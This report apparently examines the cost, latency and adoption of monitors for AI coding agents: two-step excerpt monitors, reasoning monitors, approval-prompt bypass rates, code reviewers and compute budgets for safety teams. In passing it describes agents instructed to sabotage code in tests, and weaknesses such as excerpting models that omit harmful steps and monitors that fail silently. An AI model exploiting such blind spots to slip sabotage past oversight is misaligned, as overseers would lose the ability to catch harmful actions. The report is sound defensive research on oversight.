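Most of a monitor's cost comes from reading, so a developer can have a cheap model read the record and a better model make the decision. The cheap model copies out the passages that bear on whether the agent did something wrong. The better model sees only those passages and a description of the task, and gives the score.

The 2026 paper that proposed this two-step monitor tested it on short programming problems in which some agents had also been told to sabotage the code. At a false alarm rate of 1%, using GPT-4.1-mini for both steps caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the best of four single-step monitors using the same model. With the larger GPT-4.1 as the judge, the gain was 31.5 points, and 39 points on the subtlest sabotage. GPT-4.1-mini still did most of the reading, so the larger judge added only a modest cost.

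The savings are large if the monitor reads the session once, after it ends. Suppose the cheap model costs a quarter as much as the main model and copies out 900 tokens, and the judge costs the same as the main model, reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300.

| 60-step example session | Once, at the end | Before every action |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reader, strong judge | 5.5% | 61% |
| Strong model reads everything | 19% | 93% |

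Running the strong judge at the end of a session adds about half a percentage point to the bill. If it runs before every action instead, the developer pays for 60 sets of excerpts and 60 judgments, and the agent has to wait for two models in turn each time.

The detection gain is less certain than the saving. Pramod and colleagues tested a version in which one model was both reader and judge. With Gemma, it caught about as many attacks as a single monitor that read everything, but with Qwen3.6 it caught 86% of split tasks, compared with 95% for the single monitor. The judge can't detect an attack in a passage that the reader leaves out. In the original researchers' tests on longer sessions, the reader often left out the harmful part of the work because it misclassified it as innocent. They don't yet recommend the design for real use. Their records were at most about 40,000 tokens long, less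 than a third of the length of the example session.

Shortening the record seems to help weak monitors most. In all three test environments, the advantage of excerpts over the full record was larger for GPT-4.1-mini than for the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But leaving out all of the agent's reasoning cut too much, since monitors that saw only actions were the worst of the four kinds tested in five of eight comparisons.

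### More reasoning for a weak monitor

OpenAI has preferred strong reviewers for its own coding agents, but its researchers have also studied weak ones. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that a weak monitor checking a strong agent does better when it reasons for longer. Longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's private reasoning.

The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears, so guessing scores 0.25. The positive cases include both sabotage and harmless facts about the agent's work, such as whether it used a particular theorem or let a hint sway its answer. The result therefore supports giving a weak monitor more time in general, but it can't be converted into a miss rate for harmful actions.

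This extra reasoning costs little money on the smallest models. If Haiku 5.5 wrote 3,000 tokens before each of the 60 actions, it would add 9 cents, or about 5%, to an Opus 5.5 agent's bill. But at 100 tokens per second, each check would take 30 seconds, lengthening the session from 12 minutes to 42. A small monitor that reasons at length is therefore better suited to reviewing actions after they have run.

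Asking an ordinary model to think step by step is less dependable. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, this raised Gemma's AUC on split tasks by 0.013 to 0.036 while using 49 to 80 times as many output tokens, but it lowered Qwen3.6's AUC by 0.004 to 0.024. Pramod and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that combining three different monitors produced 2.4 times the gain of combining three copies of one. Three monitors at Luna's price would add only about 4% to the cost of the Astra session.

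A tight limit on output can also ruin a reasoning monitor. When Pramod and colleagues left Qwen3.6's reasoning on, the model reached its output limit before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest possible score. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.50, the same as guessing, while output per session rose from 3,900 tokens to 13,900. A monitor that fails this way raises no alarms, so it can look accurate on ordinary traffic. Pramod and colleagues suggest counting the different scores the monitor gives, which fell from 303 to 10 in this case. This check needs no labeled examples and would be sensible with Haiku 5.5, whose reasoning users can't turn off.

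A developer can also change the main model to make it easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller main model that reasons for longer can often perform almost as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is much easier to monitor. Asking the main model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the main model's reasoning in response also helped. Both methods use more compute, but nearly all of it goes to the main model, so the cost of running the monitor would barely rise.

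## When cost or delay leads people to drop the monitor

Users can often turn a check off, usually because it interrupts or slows their work. Companies decide whether to pay for a check on all of their traffic, so they look at the total bill. No one seems to have published a percentage of cost or a number of seconds beyond which either group generally drops a monitor. The evidence is usage data from one coding tool, a few product decisions, and some statements about what companies can afford.

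### Users who skip approval

The best usage data concern Claude Code's approval prompts, which ask a person to judge each action. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% have one allowing an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of users with rules, so between about a quarter and a half of active users had one of these broad rules.

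Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People may be willing to read one important question carefully and still click through dozens of small ones. (They may also reject a plan just because they would prefer a different one.)

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Inexperience therefore doesn't explain the habit. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it acknowledged that constant prompts prevent users from leaving a long task to run unattended, and it advised people to bypass permissions only in isolated environments. Some of the 25% of sessions presumably ran in such environments, where skipping the prompts is reasonable.

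These users were avoiding a question they had to answer. A monitor that takes a second and needs no answer is much less of a nuisance, so the figures can't show how people would react to a session that runs 8% slower or costs 20% more.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a monitor by Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Engineers there hated approving every command, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions entirely. So Zhou built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model, which approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

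### A code reviewer that comments less

OpenAI's automated code reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that users will bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome". OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real bugs the reviewer finds) in return for higher precision (the share of its comments that are correct). Auto mode's second stage makes a similar trade-off, missing more harmful actions in order to block far fewer harmless ones.

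Trębacz and colleagues use this formula for the value of showing a comment:

value = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs five minutes to check a comment, and a wrong comment distracts them for another five. If the bug would have wasted an hour, the comment is worth showing when it is at least 15% likely to be right. If the bug would have wasted only ten minutes, that threshold rises to 67%. A reviewer following this rule would report a doubtful bug only if it were serious.

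By contrast, OpenAI prefers an oversensitive automated checker for scoring code during training, because false alarms there don't waste a developer's time.

A slower review can also be less annoying if it makes fewer mistakes. In the fastest design, the reviewer sees only the lines that changed and often misses how they affect the rest of the program. When OpenAI gave the reviewer the whole code repository and let it run code, it found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. A bigger token budget mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, the share of bugs caught fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, so a review with a small budget may be least reliable on the code that agents produce.

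By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, which suggests that its users find it useful. OpenAI didn't report how many people would have abandoned a noisier version, so its warning that people will bypass a noisy reviewer is based on experience rather than an experiment.

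### How much delay people accept

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes switching its code reviewer to a more advanced reasoning model. Reviews took 16% longer and the rate of positive feedback rose by 6%, a trade-off GitHub considers right. The reviewer also leaves no comment when it has nothing useful to add, which happens in 29% of reviews.

GitHub doesn't say how long a review takes or whether anyone turned the reviewer off because of the delay. A 16% increase would add 29 seconds to a three-minute review, during which the author could do something else. An agent waiting for permission to run a command can't continue, so the same percentage delay could be harder to accept.

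How much the delay matters also depends on whether anyone is watching the agent. Zhou usually has three or four sessions open at once, and he once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. At the worked example's pace of 12 seconds per step, one-second checks on a third of the steps would take about 11 minutes of that night, and he would hardly notice. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, works in bursts of about 20 minutes. The same checks would take about half a minute of each burst, probably while he was waiting for the result. Vorwerck says he wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks, and he finds auto mode far faster than permission prompts. He doesn't mention noticing the checks, but Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article.

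### Who pays for auto mode's classifier

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens. It announced this along with its decision to make auto mode the default. Users who had already chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch, and those whose administrator had set a default saw no change.

Anthropic planned to extend both the default and the free checks to its other customers within about a month. By late November the default had reached every plan and provider, with exceptions such as organizations set up for US health-privacy rules. The free checks had reached only some of those other customers. According to Anthropic's documentation, classifier calls still count toward token usage on Enterprise plans, through the Claude API, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.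 Sessions where the review runs on Anthropic's own servers are an exception because they have no separate calls to bill.

Some companies route their traffic through a gateway, a program between their employees and the model provider. A gateway can strip out the request for a review or the results. Claude Code then goes back to sending its own classifier requests, which these customers pay for. Once it has switched to these requests for the rest of the session, it shows a notice about the charges.

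Anthropic has also made it easy for users to stop answering approval prompts without giving up all checks. When Claude Code asks for approval of a shell command, the user can approve it and switch to auto mode in the same answer.

Anthropic may have made the classifier free and switched it on by default because it worried that users would turn it off, but it doesn't give this as its reason for dropping the charge. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, so auto mode may lead customers to use more of the main model, which could be another reason. Anthropic doesn't say how many users avoided auto mode while they had to pay for its checks, or whether more of them kept it on afterward.

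### What a company will pay on all traffic

A disagreement about chat monitoring centered on the total cost. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared commercial products that screen prompts with general-purpose models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. The general-purpose models did much better. In a small trial on 100 prompts, a vote among three of them raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, but it required three checks per prompt.

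The forum version of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* responds to the objection that such monitoring doubles inference costs and adds delay. It accepts this "to some extent" but says the tradeoff is worth considering, partly because modern models are relatively inexpensive.

A commenter on the forum disagreed, arguing that a low price per query is beside the point because a company has to pay for the monitor on an enormous number of queries. Having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the compute for the whole deployment, which the commenter thought wasn't worth paying for "at current margins". The commenter added that developers already know more compute improves detection. Stronger monitoring could still make sense for customers whose use is safety-critical.

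In reply, the researchers suggested having Claude Sonnet monitor Claude Opus, which they guessed would add about 10%. They hadn't tested this. On the long chat prompts that Anthropic described in 2025, a Sonnet 4 monitor reading every exchange would have added about 18% to the list-price cost of Opus 4. With shorter prompts and longer answers, it would have added less, so 10% was plausible for some traffic.

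The commenter also thought that false alarms would limit adoption, because users hate having harmless requests refused and would be annoyed even if the monitor were 99% accurate. A company could therefore reject a monitor that it can easily afford.

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some recent launches, the share of total compute used for this reasoning was "as high as 16%". If that total includes the Safety Reasoner itself, the model added up to 19% to the compute used for everything else.

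That figure is the top of a range, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a limit. The company often starts a launch with stricter policies, uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them, and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In some areas it saves compute by using small classifiers to select what the Safety Reasoner reads. It also runs some reviews asynchronously so that users don't wait. The Safety Reasoner mostly judges content, such as generated images and answers about biology, so the 16% doesn't measure how much compute OpenAI would use to check an agent's commands.

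Anthropic accepted a similar overhead in its first published chat classifiers, then cut it to about 1%. Both companies evidently tried to reduce the overhead once they had a working system, but neither has named a level at which it would stop monitoring.

### Safety teams with little compute

A monitor may have to fit the budget of a few employees instead of the company's. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a rushed AI company that doesn't take the risk of misaligned models seriously, though ten of its employees do. They are free to start projects but have little influence, so they can only do things that the company finds easier to tolerate than to stop.

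Shlegeris describes a group of ten people working on safety inside an AI company. Their safety measures would have to use little compute, and he sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's total. The measures would also have to be easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company would reverse anything that made other people's work harder. A monitor could still be complicated if only the ten people had to deal with the complications.

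Readers of *Ten people on the inside* thought 3% of the company's compute was too much for a group of ten. A proportional share for ten of about 1,000 researchers would be 1%, and one reader lowered this to perhaps 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other uses of the chips. The case for 3% was that the company might grant extra compute for some of the group's projects, such as monitoring internal use of the models, because they would look reasonable for several reasons.

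The budget for monitoring depends on how much of the company's compute its own agents use. Suppose the agents use 10%, and the ten people use their entire budget to monitor them. The right-hand column lists monitors from earlier examples, with their overheads.

| Group's share of company compute | Overhead it could pay for | A monitor it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | Strong model reading each session once (19%) |
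| 1% | 10% | Quarter-price model reading each session once (5%) |
| 0.3% | 3% | GPT-6 Luna checking every step of an Astra agent (1.4%) |

Even the smallest budget would cover some monitoring of every action. But if internal agents used half of the company's compute, a group with 0.3% of the company's compute could use only 0.6% as much for monitoring as the agents used. Even with Luna, it would have to skip more than half of the sessions.

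The reader who suggested 0.3% thought disruption to other people's work was a bigger obstacle than compute. In that reader's view, almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work, because production systems are complicated and even getting information means bothering someone. Monitoring internal agents after they have acted seemed like a feasible exception, especially if the same analysis also produced information the company wanted. A blocking monitor would be harder to introduce, since everyone who uses an agent would notice the delays and false alarms.

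### After an incident

The amount a company will pay can change quickly after something goes wrong. One task Shlegeris gives the ten employees is to collect concrete evidence of risk, so that the company becomes more willing to act on it. Srikumar and Nguyen expect companies to build monitoring for agents eventually, and ask whether they will start now or wait until a public failure forces them to. In computer security, they write, monitoring built after a breach has always cost more than monitoring built in advance.

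OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. After the incident, the company extended its monitoring and accepted an overhead of about 20% on its riskiest work. But it was already monitoring almost all of its internal coding traffic, so it wasn't the kind of reluctant company Shlegeris had in mind.

Evidence of risk might not help at an irresponsible developer. One reader of the essay warned that such a company could stop its staff from publishing this evidence or looking for it. Another thought the company might conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and avoid hiring them.

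### When a check pays for itself

In a simple calculation, a check is worth running if:

share of actions that are harmful × share caught × loss per harmful action > cost per check + false alarm rate × cost per false alarm + cost of waiting

Suppose a check costs 0.9 cents, about what Wu and colleagues estimated for one classifier call in their test of auto mode. The check misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, which are auto mode's published error rates. A false alarm costs 5 cents, roughly the price of an extra step by the agent, and a harmful action that goes through costs $1,000.

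Checking an action then costs 0.92 cents on average, including false alarms, and checking a harmful one saves $830 on average. Checking saves more than it costs if more than about 1 action in 90,000 is harmful, which at 20 checks per session is one harmful action in about 4,500 sessions.

If a person paid $100 an hour waits one second for each check, the wait costs 2.8 cents, three times as much as the check itself. This raises the threshold to about one harmful action in 22,000, or one in about 1,100 sessions. The threshold depends even more on the size of the loss.

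| Loss per harmful action | Threshold if nobody waits | Threshold if a person waits one second |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 220 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

Srikumar and Nguyen advise monitoring according to risk. They contrast an agent that summarizes meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. A simple calculation supports their advice. If a mistake in the notes costs $10 to fix, there would have to be a hundred times as many harmful actions to justify the same monitor as there would if each mistake cost $1,000.

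A cheaper monitor makes little difference when someone is waiting for the checks. Even if they were free, the threshold would move only from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 30,000. False alarms can also cost much more than 5 cents each. If each one took three minutes of the same person's time, it would cost $5, and the threshold would be about 1 in 29,000 even if nobody waited for the checks.

The person who decides whether to run the monitor may not bear the full loss from a harmful action. Suppose an employee pays nothing for the check but values the waiting time at $100 an hour, and would personally bear only a tenth of a $1,000 loss. The check is then worthwhile to the employee only if more than about 1 action in 3,000 is harmful. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the employee would turn off a check that the employer would want on. This is one reason for a company to control the setting centrally,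 and Claude Code lets administrators set the starting mode for a whole organization.

We don't know how often an agent's actions would cause a serious loss, and the number of blocked actions is a poor substitute. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial by auto mode, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 8% of sessions with 20 checks would include a denial even if every action were harmless. Gusto's sessions may have more or fewer checks than that, so the share of denials that were useful could be large or close to zero.

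### When the alternative is manual approval

The calculation so far compares the monitor with having no check. If the user would otherwise approve each action by hand, the monitor can save money even when no action is harmful.

Under the same assumptions, the monitor costs 3.7 cents per action, including one second of waiting. A person who takes five seconds to answer a prompt costs 14 cents. The monitor is cheaper unless the person answers in less than about 1.3 seconds, and nobody can judge an unfamiliar command that fast. In Anthropic's study, human testers also caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

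Careful manual review can still be worthwhile for some actions. Suppose a person spends 30 seconds on each action, at a cost of 83 cents, and never misses a harmful one. If each harmful action costs $1,000, manual review beats the monitor only when more than about 1 action in 210 is harmful. If each costs $100,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 21,000.

Some of the engineers in Anthropic's article behave roughly this way. Kunsman weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and when he works on production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and verifies each action himself. Zhou uses auto mode for all of his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.
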